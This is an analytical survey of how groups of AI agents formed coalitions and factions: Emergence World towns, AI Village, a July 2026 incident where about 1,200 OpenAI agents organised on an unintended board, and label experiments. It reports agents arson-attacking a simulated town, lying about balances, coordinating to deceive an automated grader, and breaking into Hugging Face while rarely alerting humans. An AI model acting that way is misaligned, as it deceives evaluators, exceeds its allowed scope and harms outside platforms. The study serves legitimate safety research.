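Flora, a "resource strategist", and Mira, a "behavior analyst", were the best-known group in any of the towns. Both lived in the mixed town and ran on Gemini. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the experiment, gives a day-by-day account.

The two agents labelled each other romantic partners and shared memories through one of the town's tools. On day 4, three agents ran out of energy after a change in economic policy, and Mira described their deaths as a successful purge. On day 5, Flora burned the town hall and the public library, and Mira burned the police station. The other agents drafted an "Agent Removal Act" to expel them. After the town's government broke down and the partnership began to fail, Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves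 coherence".

Akkil and colleagues attribute 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes to these two agents. The two shared information and attacked the same kinds of target at about the same time, which is better evidence of joint action than a declared alliance. What they gained is less clear. Closing the town hall could have blocked a vote to expel them, so if they were acting strategically, they would have set their fires shortly before such votes. Burning the police station achieved nothing because complaints had no effect, though the agents may not have known that. Researchers could also check the logs of votes and payments to see whether the two backed each other's grant pitches or paid for each other's energy. The published accounts do not report this, so it is uncertain whether the pair was a coalition.

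The designers' text supplied much of the material for the story. Flora's role description recommended using resources "to build loyalty or destabilize rivals", while Mira's called for trust tests and strategic information. Every agent's prompt encouraged hugging, kissing and flirting. It also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "Influence", one of the needs agents had to maintain, but added that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Nobody told Flora and Mira to become partners or burn the town hall, but a model writing a drama from this material could easily have produced the same plot.

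Both agents ran on Gemini, but this may be a coincidence, since 8 of the 45 possible pairs in the mixed town, about 18 percent, shared a model. The town's two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, also worked together, citing each other's research in their blogs. But these pairs attracted attention because they were striking, and the Claude agents had fewer neighbours to choose from as others died. Agents are also less likely to have sorted themselves by model name here, because each agent's prompt named its own model but the list of residents did not name anyone else's, unless agents told one another.

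Verdict quotes the company's description of Mira's vote as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". The vote was decisive only because other agents had already voted the same way, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the act would have passed later without Mira. Voting for one's own removal is difficult to explain as the pursuit of an advantage, since it ended any chance of earning credits or rebuilding the alliance. A tragic exit fits the role-play reading better. Restarting the town from just before the vote, perhaps fifty times, would show how often Mira makes this choice.

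### Does each model have a social character?

The popular conclusion from the experiment is that Claude agents build orderly societies, Grok agents destroy them, Gemini agents are creative and violent, and GPT agents keep talking until they starve. There is some good evidence that the model matters. The towns started with the same characters and ended very differently. The character Kade, a "risk researcher" instructed to take chances that others avoid, can be compared directly across towns. Crimes made up 3.6 percent of Kade's actions in the Grok town. When Claude played Kade, the character committed no crimes in the Claude town and three in the mixed town, where they made up 0.07 percent of its actions.

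A bigger problem is that the company reports only one representative run per town and does not give the number of runs, though it says it ran each configuration "several times" and saw the same general outcome. The ten agents in a town also spend two weeks reacting to one another, so they do not count as ten independent tests of a model. If Blackbox attacks first and nine others respond, most of the resulting violence has a single cause. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the world and filled it with Grok agents, runs with identical rules varied widely. In one of their studies, a single agent, instigated by its prompt, committed 86 to 100 percent of the crimes.

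Agents on the same model also behaved very differently within the mixed town. Crimes made up 7.8 percent of actions for Flora, 3.1 percent for Mira and 0.6 percent for Anchor, the third Gemini agent. Anchor had the lowest rate even though its role was to create conflict, with physical confrontation as one suggested method. A fixed Gemini character cannot explain these differences. Role, chance and the partnership between Flora and Mira might, but the experiment can't separate them because each role in the mixed town stayed with one model. Rotating the roles between models over several runs would make these explanations much easier to separate.

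Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, an effect they call normative drift. They cite the Grok agents, which committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions in the Grok town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure covers all ten roles and the second only three. The paper also credits the drop to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority" but praises the Claude pair for working steadily among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, since two of the mixed town's ten agents committed nine tenths of its crimes.

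The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad habits is even weaker. Emergence AI writes that agents that had been peaceful among their own kind "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". This refers to three offences by Kade, all on day 10 and all against Flora, which had burned Kade's home twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. Kade's behaviour changed, but it retaliated against one arsonist rather than adopting the arsonist's norms, because a Claude agent that had learned to steal from its neighbours would also have robbed agents that had done it no harm.

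The Claude town had a clean criminal record, but agents there still lied. The researchers checked agents' pleas for help against their actual balances and confirmed 18 cases in the town in which an agent claimed to have no credits while holding some. This was the highest number in any town, partly because the Claude town's ten agents survived all 15 days and so had more opportunities to lie. The Grok town died out in four days and had four cases, which is nearly the same daily rate. The same lie sent to five neighbours also counted as five cases.

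The company concedes much of this. It writes in its web report that the findings are not "causal claims about the underlying models", and the paper rejects any ranking of models based on one configuration. Akkil and colleagues add that they chose cheaper models to keep costs down, and that each developer's best model might have behaved differently. On the project's GitHub page, *Emergence World*, Emergence AI announces a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. If the company publishes more than one run of each town, the new season would test whether the differences persist across model generations.

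### Ninety-eight percent in favour

The Claude town's voting record could reflect a real consensus, since ten agents that want much the same things should agree often. The agents had similar dispositions and shared a prompt that praised scientific discovery. They also passed laws in keeping with that prompt, such as a rule that public claims must be testable.

The voting procedure also raises the approval rate. The proposer automatically counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal passes as soon as six other agents back it. The remaining three may never vote, in which case any objections they have aren't counted. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which is consistent with voting usually ending at or near the sixth vote.

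Even so, there was strikingly little opposition. Of the 332 votes cast in 15 days, 98% were in favor, which leaves about seven against. Defeating a proposal takes four votes against, so the agents can have voted down at most one or two of the 58. They had explicit instructions not to "simply vote 'for' everything", and agents in the Gemini town, who had the same instructions, opposed proposals much more often. Emergence AI describes the Claude town's politics as a "rubber-stamp dynamic".

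This looks more like the agreeableness of Smallville's residents than a consensus reached through argument, though incentives may have contributed. An agent regains Influence when its proposal is accepted, so agents all benefit when they approve one another's ideas. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by submitting a law and, some days later, its opposite. Agents with settled views should reject one of the two, merely agreeable agents would pass both, and agents trading favours would give more weight to who proposed each law.

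Explicit trades of this kind were rarely completed. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all the towns the researchers could confirm only two completed vote purchases and no bribes. In one purchase, the recipient publicly returned the money. In the other, Grok's Flora and Genome each promised to support the other's proposal, and both did so. Their bargain meets more of the definition of a coalition than most of the declared alliances do, because both agents gained something and kept their word. However, it required little of them, and a single exchange isn't enough to make them a lasting group.

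### AI Village

In AI Village, each agent has a computer, email and shared documents, and the agents talk in a group chat. The project has no hunger, theft or simulated buildings. It is run by AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. It began with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 working eight hours a day by mid-2026, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents run on models from several companies. They usually receive a shared goal for one to three weeks, such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty, and every few weeks they choose their own goals.

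Agents in the AI Village work on the real internet, so their results can be checked against evidence other than their own accounts. But the Village has no control group, and its goals and membership keep changing. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, compares it to a field site. It is useful for noticing how groups of agents go wrong, but the causes are hard to establish there.

The agents did divide work, but only loosely and temporarily. When they had to plan something together that people would carry out in the physical world, Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, Gemini 2.5 reduced it to a scavenger hunt, and OpenAI's o3 began designing flowcharts and data systems. The others called each suggestion brilliant and added to it, and no agent had the task of rejecting ideas. Within five minutes, the plan included time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule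 covering 24 time zones, and the project collapsed because it was too complex.

Kozobarich describes no lasting subgroups or elected leaders. The closest thing to factional politics was a game in which the agents built a role-playing game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into its code. Each agent rolled a virtual die every morning to find out whether it was a saboteur that day. Because the roles changed daily, the saboteurs had little chance to form a stable faction.

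The rules produced suspicion anyway. DeepSeek noticed irregular spacing in GPT-5's code, translated it into a string of Es and Gs, and presented it as a possible hidden egg. There was no hidden message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied admitting it. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but several agents still began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A majority in such a group can therefore form around a confident statement without any shared interest, so votes are weak evidence of allegiance.

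Once the agents shared a version of events, it could be hard to change. They once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, some interpreted the correction as gaslighting, and a later village history described the episode as the moment when the agents chose to trust their collective experience over the authorities. The agents in this account resemble a faction in some ways, with a shared grievance and an opposing side, though their opponents were the humans running the project. The story also follows a very familiar plot, and the history does not show that the agents later protected one another or resisted instructions because of the episode.

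The agents write many records of this kind, including onboarding guides, lessons learned and letters to their future selves, but they seldom use them. They do not direct newcomers to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down. Giving them a tool to search the Village's history did not solve the problem. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, where written artifacts helped create a collective memory only when later agents reused them.

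The harness puts each agent's own memory file into its prompt at the start of every session. The agent periodically chooses what to add to the file and summarises it when it grows too long, so conclusions tend to stay in the file without the doubts attached to them. During the sabotage game, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". That agent would read the accusation again in later sessions, but it might never read the full account in the archive.

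## The July 2026 message board: how about 1,200 agents organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves on a message board that nobody had intended to exist, unlike the chat that AI Village's organisers provide for its agents. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, but they worked together to deceive the test's automated grader and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

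The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Two of the researchers are at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one is at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including their private reasoning, and a nearly complete copy of the board. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

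Unlike the residents of Emergence World, these agents had a technical task and no character to play. They chose their own names, often based on their task numbers, and nobody had planned for them to socialise.

### A problem that many agents shared

According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join if they had more time to reason.

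This gave the members a common interest in finding a general way to get a pass from the grader, since the solution to one task is of little use to an agent with a different task. The members were also not typical of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 percent of them, and tended to be the ones that were stuck and kept trying.

### From a request for help to joint projects

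The board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a short message in the agents' shared software store, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. The founder also seems not to have realised that its message helped set off the others, since it took the flood of messages as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

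Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. Agents with identical tasks also formed teams, which made sense because any answer would serve every member. By 10 July, most messages concerned larger projects, in which dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks looked for a general way to get past the grader.

Agents used the board mainly to exchange knowledge. Across the whole period, about 53 percent of the non-file messages that Wijk and colleagues could categorise shared information or ideas, 27 percent were questions or requests, and only 5 percent dealt with coordination, such as assigning or stopping work. The coordination figure is probably too low, because they sorted messages by how they began, so an assignment written as a reply would count as information.

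The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of the joint projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. In total, 700 agents participated, a smaller share of all those that ever used the board, presumably because many arrived later or had already stopped running.

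Few agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the automated labels in detail. Some agents also joined because their peers were taking part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

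The 90 percent figure is weak evidence of discipline, because agents that run on the same model, face the same problem and read the same news would probably make similar decisions even if each decided alone.

### Mailboxes, holds and signatures

The agents developed several institutions that nobody had designed. The personal mailbox is the easiest to trace. An agent created the first clear example on the evening of 9 July because the board's main list had become too long, but no agent ever posted in that mailbox. About five hours later, another agent ran into the same problem and came up with the same solution, apparently without seeing the first attempt. A few minutes later it looked for a colleague's mailbox, found none, and posted on the main board as usual.

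This second version spread. About eight hours after it appeared, a different agent opened its own mailbox, and within seven minutes another agent had examined and deliberately copied it. The investigators' automated count found 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. Language models' training data describes mailboxes, so it is not remarkable that agents invented them twice. But the agents adopted them to solve a practical problem, and most of the later spread may well have come from copying.

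Agents also appointed "owners" for shared work and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to prevent others from interfering with it. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing to the file.

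A veto could also stop an agent's plan. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the plan after another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person).

Other agents treated the same rules as a formality. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when it received none, though most agents could not have noticed the message in that time. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and a third observed that many agents were ignoring a HOLD. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often followed these conventions sensibly, but they give no rate of compliance. Researchers could estimate one by comparing how often other agents changed a shared file before and after its owner called for a HOLD.

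Digital signatures came last. On 13 July, an agent realised that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Anyone could post under any name, so agents began to sign important messages. Each signing agent used a secret key to produce its signatures and published a matching key that others could use to check them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from the agent that posted the first.

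A signature of this kind shows only that the same agent wrote two messages, not that the agent has any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The scheme appeared after many of the board's users had stopped running, so it played little part in how the larger projects worked.

### A coordinator and its recruiters

About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with the same task as the founder asked for the founder's notes and promised to credit it. The newcomer had a much larger budget left. The founder decided that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

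The newcomer became the board's most important coordinator. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, including around 20 percent on 9 July and 5 percent two days later. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about one in six to nearly half.

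These figures show that the coordinator was influential but did not control the other agents. Even at its peak, other agents issued about four fifths of the assignments, and many had been working on the same projects before it arrived. Its position rested partly on the founder's notes and its large budget, whereas Ada in the Minecraft colony apparently owed hers to being listed first in a directory. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The original coordinator contributed some assignments, but seemed to lose interest after the agents it sent found nothing useful to its own plans. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

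It is unclear whether the organisation could have survived without its leaders. In the early hours of 12 July, a large number of agents stopped running at once, probably because something external shut them down. An automated analysis had identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all of them were gone by then or soon after. Activity fell sharply, but so many ordinary members had also disappeared that the drop is weak evidence of how much the leaders mattered.

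The coordinator also assigned some long-running agents to recruit others. Several projects needed experiments that could ruin the run of the agent carrying them out, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer.

### Agents that gave up their own chance

Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed. Agents that had obtained their answer illegitimately called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to notice and disqualify them. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried that volunteering "forfeits our chance". Others urged it to go ahead, and it finally reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators found this case late and could not determine what happened next.

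Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A colleague told it that it was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the information would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commitment". The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have agreed, though the account does not confirm that it ran the experiment. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators describes agents as often pressuring one another "in a very human way".

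Some volunteers lost their runs. One agreed to try something that might crash its system permanently, said it would report the result, and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The agent that proposed one of these experiments was more careful with its own run. After others had tried early versions, it considered a more ambitious version. It thought the experiment could help in fewer than 5 percent of the remaining cases and that the risk to its own task might exceed 20 percent. It abandoned the plan minutes before submitting its answer.

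Poisoned agents were good recruits because they expected to lose little by helping many others. Suppose an agent puts its own chance of passing at 1 percent, and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes to add 0.3 for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse, so these volunteers did give something up for the group, though they thought it was very little. None of the published cases clearly shows an agent abandoning a task that it still expected to pass.

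The volunteers also underestimated what they were giving up. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so poisoned agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had. But what the volunteers believed they were giving up is the better measure of their loyalty, because they based their decision on that belief.

### One coalition or several factions

The agents meet much of the definition of a coalition. They coordinated for a gain they could all share, and some made sacrifices to help achieve it. A lone agent also could not have completed some of the experiments, because the results became available only after the agent that ran them had shut down.

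The agents' cooperation never produced the joint gain. By 13 July, they had not found a general way to deceive the grader, and the check they were trying to defeat did not exist. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the effort as "a failed metagame". A coalition can be real and still pursue a mistaken goal, but the mistake makes it hard to tell how much of the organisation was useful, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

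There is less evidence of lasting factions. The published conflicts arose when agents needed the same file or ignored one another's holds, and none involved two lasting groups. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack on 11 July, which would be surprising if they had belonged to rival groups.

Teams with identical tasks were the best candidates for factions, because their members shared an interest that others did not. Agents preferred work that would help with their own task, and a few did only that. But most shared what they found with everyone, and the investigators noticed no free-riding, such as agents working only on their own problem while encouraging others to do the general research. Explicit bargains were rare, though two agents did agree to run the same helper program for each other.

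The board therefore seems best described as one loose coalition of overlapping project teams, though this description is provisional because nobody has published a community analysis of the board. The data for a network exist, since at least 24,778 messages were addressed to or from a named agent. As with Moltbook, the null model should shuffle contacts only among agents that were active in the same hour. If agents with the same task helped one another much more than this model predicts, and withheld help from outsiders they could have assisted, the task teams would look more like factions.

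The board as a whole also resembled a faction in some ways in relation to the people running the test. Agents called one another "peers" and sometimes treated the board as an authority. One agent that saw an exposed private key asked the board, not a person, to contain the problem. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting people to what was happening, but none did. But the agents don't seem to have regarded humans as an opposing camp, since they rarely discussed deceiving people, as opposed to the automated grader.

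A few agents stayed out of the attack. One decided that the activity was malicious and avoided it. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI's account of an agent that refused and called the activity "clearly unethical". Wijk and colleagues describe pressure on agents that hesitated over risky experiments, but no punishment for refusing to join the attack.

### What training and prompts contributed

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the society was much less diverse than one might expect of 1,200 agents. Sharing a model may explain how agents understood very terse messages from strangers, and why two of them invented the same mailbox.

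OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and the training process reinforced this. Agents had used an earlier board on the same kind of software store since May, until OpenAI erased it in early July, before the test began. The model had been in training while that board existed, so the habit of looking for other agents could have survived in the model after the messages were erased. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a separate group of OpenAI agents had already used a German wiki as a message board.

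Three later experiments suggest that small changes in the set-up can determine whether agents start to coordinate:

- *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate effectively with others. They then asked other agents for help much more often.
- *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one configuration line listing a shared board was enough for agents to start using it to coordinate. In the control condition, the line listed a read-only copy of a site instead, although the board was still running.
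- *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) removed an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". One model had coordinated in 50 of 50 simulated worlds with this instruction, and did so in only 1 of 50 without it.

The last result is striking because the deleted instruction did not mention other agents. It probably mattered because an agent that looks again has a second chance to notice what others have left. But none of these findings reproduces the recruiters, vetoes or sacrifices. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, agents asked for help, but none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent gave another a key.

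The agents' willingness to give up their own scores needs a further explanation, since training normally rewards a model for succeeding at its task. *Reward sacrifice generalizes* proposes that the behaviour carries over from cooperative training, in which helping the team often leads to success. Participants in the discussion of *Self-sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* consider an analogy with evolution, in which training reinforces sacrifice if agents can recognise others with the same disposition and help only them. One objection is that training reinforces what a model did during a run rather than selecting among random mutations, as evolution does.

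*Liquid intelligence* also considers whether an agent has good reason to cooperate with exact copies of itself because they will probably make the same choice. It raises the question of why the agents' cooperation did not extend to the people running the company. Cooperation between copies would explain this, but a general wish to be helpful would not. The mixture of models could help test the explanation. If agents on the research model helped one another more readily than they helped equally useful GPT-5.6 Sol agents, that would support it, provided they could tell the two apart.

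### An investigation that relied on AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not have read them all in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, which Greenblatt semi-jokingly called a "slop-vestigation".

These AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they noticed no instance of this.

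The number of signed messages is fairly certain, because a computer can verify each signature. The growth of the board is also well documented, and the analysts traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the transcripts. The coordinator's 10 percent share is much less certain, because it compares counts from two different ways of identifying an assignment. Claims about the agents' motives depend even more on interpretation. A long-running agent that writes about "owners", "teams" and "phases" may be part of a working organisation, or it may be using an organisation's vocabulary to describe a loose crowd.

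*Walter Mitty Effects* describes a dispute over whether the incident was an early machine civilisation or an ordinary security failure. Both sides have a point, because poor isolation made the board possible but does not explain why agents then set up vetoes and recruited volunteers. The investigators' search for team structures across all the transcripts could have revealed the most about this organisation, but they did not have time to read much of what it found. People could trace a random sample of assignments from the first message to the final result to see how often the agents did the work rather than only talking about it.

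## Controlled experiments on group labels, conventions and committed minorities

Nobody can rerun the July message board with one feature changed. Some researchers therefore build much smaller societies, in which they set the payoffs, control what each agent sees and repeat every run dozens of times. The agents do little more than vote, share points or pick letters, but when two conditions produce different results, the researchers know what caused the difference.

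### Two games with and without labels

The label experiment by Del Giudice and colleagues uses groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open models. In the leader election game, every agent votes for a candidate each round and sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. Agents see only the messages addressed to them. The group wins once one candidate has three quarters of the votes, and loses if none does after 20 rounds. In the exclusion game, agents vote to remove peers. Each removal takes about two thirds of the votes, and the group wins when few enough agents remain.

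The models and rules stay the same in every condition, and only the label next to each agent's name changes. Agents see everyone's true model family, model families shuffled so that every agent has a false one, colours such as teal and coral, or no labels.

### How the experiment decides that a group has split

The team summarises the links in its agreement network, which record how often agents adopt the votes their peers send them, in a same-label ratio:

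ratio = average link strength between agents with the same label / average link strength between agents with different labels

A ratio of 1 means no preference. With true labels, the ratio averaged between 1.65 and 2.46 in leader election and between 2.98 and 4.72 in exclusion.

The ratio reflects both whom agents message and whose votes they adopt, because a pair that never exchanged a message counts as zero. Suppose nine agents are split evenly among three labels, so each has two same-label peers and six others, and everyone adopts a sender's vote half the time regardless of label. An agent that writes to both same-label peers but only three of the others will average 0.5 with its own label and 0.25 with the rest, a ratio of 2. A high ratio can therefore come from favouritism in whom agents message, and doesn't show that they found their own camp more persuasive.

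The team also runs the Louvain method on the number of matching votes and uses AMI to compare the resulting clusters with the labels. Its four tests check:

- whether the ratios are higher than in 1,000 random reshuffles of each run's labels
- whether the average logarithm of the ratio is above 0
- whether the average AMI is above 0
- whether AMI is positive in more runs than chance would produce

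Del Giudice and colleagues declare factionalism only if a set-up passes all four tests after correction for multiple testing. Passing shows that a split is real, but the split can still be small. One set-up passed with an average AMI of only 0.18.

### What the labels did

All 24 set-ups with true or shuffled family labels passed, and none of the 12 without labels did. The table gives the range of average AMI scores across group sizes.

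| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Visible labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Visible colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

The highest scores for true families under shuffled labels, 0.18 and 0.29, come from groups with families of four, three and two agents. If every agent in such a group gets a false label, all members of one family must get the same label, so the grouping by label overlaps with the grouping by true family.

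Without a label in the prompt, the agents named their own model family in only 35 percent of answers. When the prompt gave them a false label, they repeated it in 78 percent.

The labels hurt performance much more in some settings than in others. With true labels, groups of nine took 9.8 rounds to elect a leader instead of 6.9 and generated 161,000 tokens instead of 91,000, but they still succeeded in 96 percent of runs. In exclusion with 12 agents, labels reduced the success rate from 82.5 to 50 percent. With 25 agents, exclusion succeeded in only 8 of 100 runs without labels and in none with them.

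Labels also did harm in a third task, in which the group faced a difficult science question and submitted its elected leader's answer. The success rate fell from 82 to 75 percent with nine agents and from 72 to 64 percent with twelve. In one run, a Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are "usually reliable". In the next round it adopted the wrong answer, and the group eventually elected the agent it had voted for.

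### Loyalty or a convenient way to coordinate

An agent choosing among 12 nearly identical candidates needs some way to narrow the choice, and other Gemma agents can guess the rule "vote for a fellow Gemma" without discussion. The camps may therefore result from a reasonable attempt to coordinate that fails because agents in every family do the same, leaving no candidate with three quarters of the votes. The colour results support this explanation. In exclusion, shuffled colours produced an even closer match than family names, although no agent can have had an earlier attachment to its assigned colour.

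Some messages sound more like rivalry. One agent, which ran on Qwen but carried a GPT label, wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." The agent had some reason to care who became leader, because according to the prompt the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would relay their orders. An agent could reasonably value this office, although Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes.

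Hiding each agent's own label while leaving the others visible would help separate the two explanations. Agents that use labels only to narrow the choice could still all support, say, the teal candidates, while agents that favour their own kind would no longer be able to tell which candidates share their label.

Another problem with the exclusion game is that the group wins when the number of survivors is no larger than the smallest family, so twelve agents in four families of three must get down to three. The prompt doesn't connect this target with families, but an agent that can see the labels has an obvious plan of keeping one family and removing the rest. Agents also aren't told whether removed agents share in the win, so they may try to survive. One agent proposed removing a GPT agent because this would leave GPT with two members "while keeping all other factions at 3."

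The stopping rule can't be the whole explanation, since leader election has no such target and its groups also split. But it may explain why the groups matched the labels so much more closely in exclusion. Researchers could test this by asking the same 12 agents to leave five survivors, which isn't the size of any family.

### From Tajfel's groups to agents with a history

The experiment belongs to a tradition that the psychologist Henri Tajfel began in 1970. According to *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), experimenters in the classic minimal-group task put people into meaningless groups at random and ask them to divide resources between two recipients. People often favour the recipient from their own group, although they know nothing else about either. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) adapts the task by having an agent deal with one peer whose persona resembles its own and one whose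 persona does not. This is closer to how agents meet on a platform like Chirper, but it is a less clean test of group loyalty because a persona, unlike a colour label, gives the agent information about the peer.

In Chen's experiments, past behaviour mattered more than a bare label once agents could keep points for themselves. Agents in societies of eight first played ten rounds in which they saw how members of each group treated one another. This experience increased favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points out of ten in 11 of 15 OpenAI models, and the agents extended that favouritism to strangers with the same label.

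Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones:

- When each group had favoured its own members, agents did the same.
- When everyone had divided points equally, favouritism nearly disappeared.
- When an agent's own group had favoured the other group, the agent also favoured the other group, on all 15 models.
- When the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy and the outsider generous, the 11 stronger models favoured the outsider.

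This is good evidence against a fixed attachment to one's own group. It also counts against the idea that agents are reciting the results of Tajfel's experiments, because those results would not lead them to favour outsiders. Chen attributes the behaviour to agents conforming to what they have seen their group do. GPT-6 Astra almost always divided points equally in live games, so it saw almost nothing but equal division. When shown an invented history of favouritism, it gave its own side 5.6 points more.

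The tendency to conform varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group only 0.8 points more after the same kind of history, though it was more likely to copy favouritism towards outsiders. The tendency also depends on the prompt's wording, since a plain-prose version removed the effect of history on several smaller models.

Conformity could explain how the camps in the label experiment grew, but probably not how they began. In the first round of one exclusion game, before any agent had acted, an agent labelled Nemotron was planning to work with other Nemotron agents. Comparing agents' first choice of contacts with their later choices would show how much of the grouping came from the label itself and how much came from copying.

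Chen also tested loyalty by having another group exclude, blame and rob the agent's own. With only two groups, leaving meant joining the persecutors, and hardly any agent said it would leave. Chen then added a neutral third group and deducted 3 of 10 points for changing groups. Every agent on GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra gave up the points and left, although none on either model had said it wanted to. Groups in free-running societies may also keep their members because no better group is available.

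### Labels and wrong answers

A label can also change whom an agent believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 percent of cases. When the peers belonged to the model's own colour group, the figure was 16.4 percent, and when they belonged to the other group, it was 4.2 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from discounting outsiders. In a 1990 study of people that the paper cites, the figures were 32 percent without labels, 58 percent with insiders and 8 percent with outsiders, so insiders had a much larger influence.

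When a majority from the model's own group gave a wrong answer and one peer from the other group gave the correct one, conformity to the wrong answer rose to an average of 21.4 percent across three kinds of label, compared with 16.7 percent without the dissenter. In a divided society, a correction from the other group could therefore make an error more persistent.

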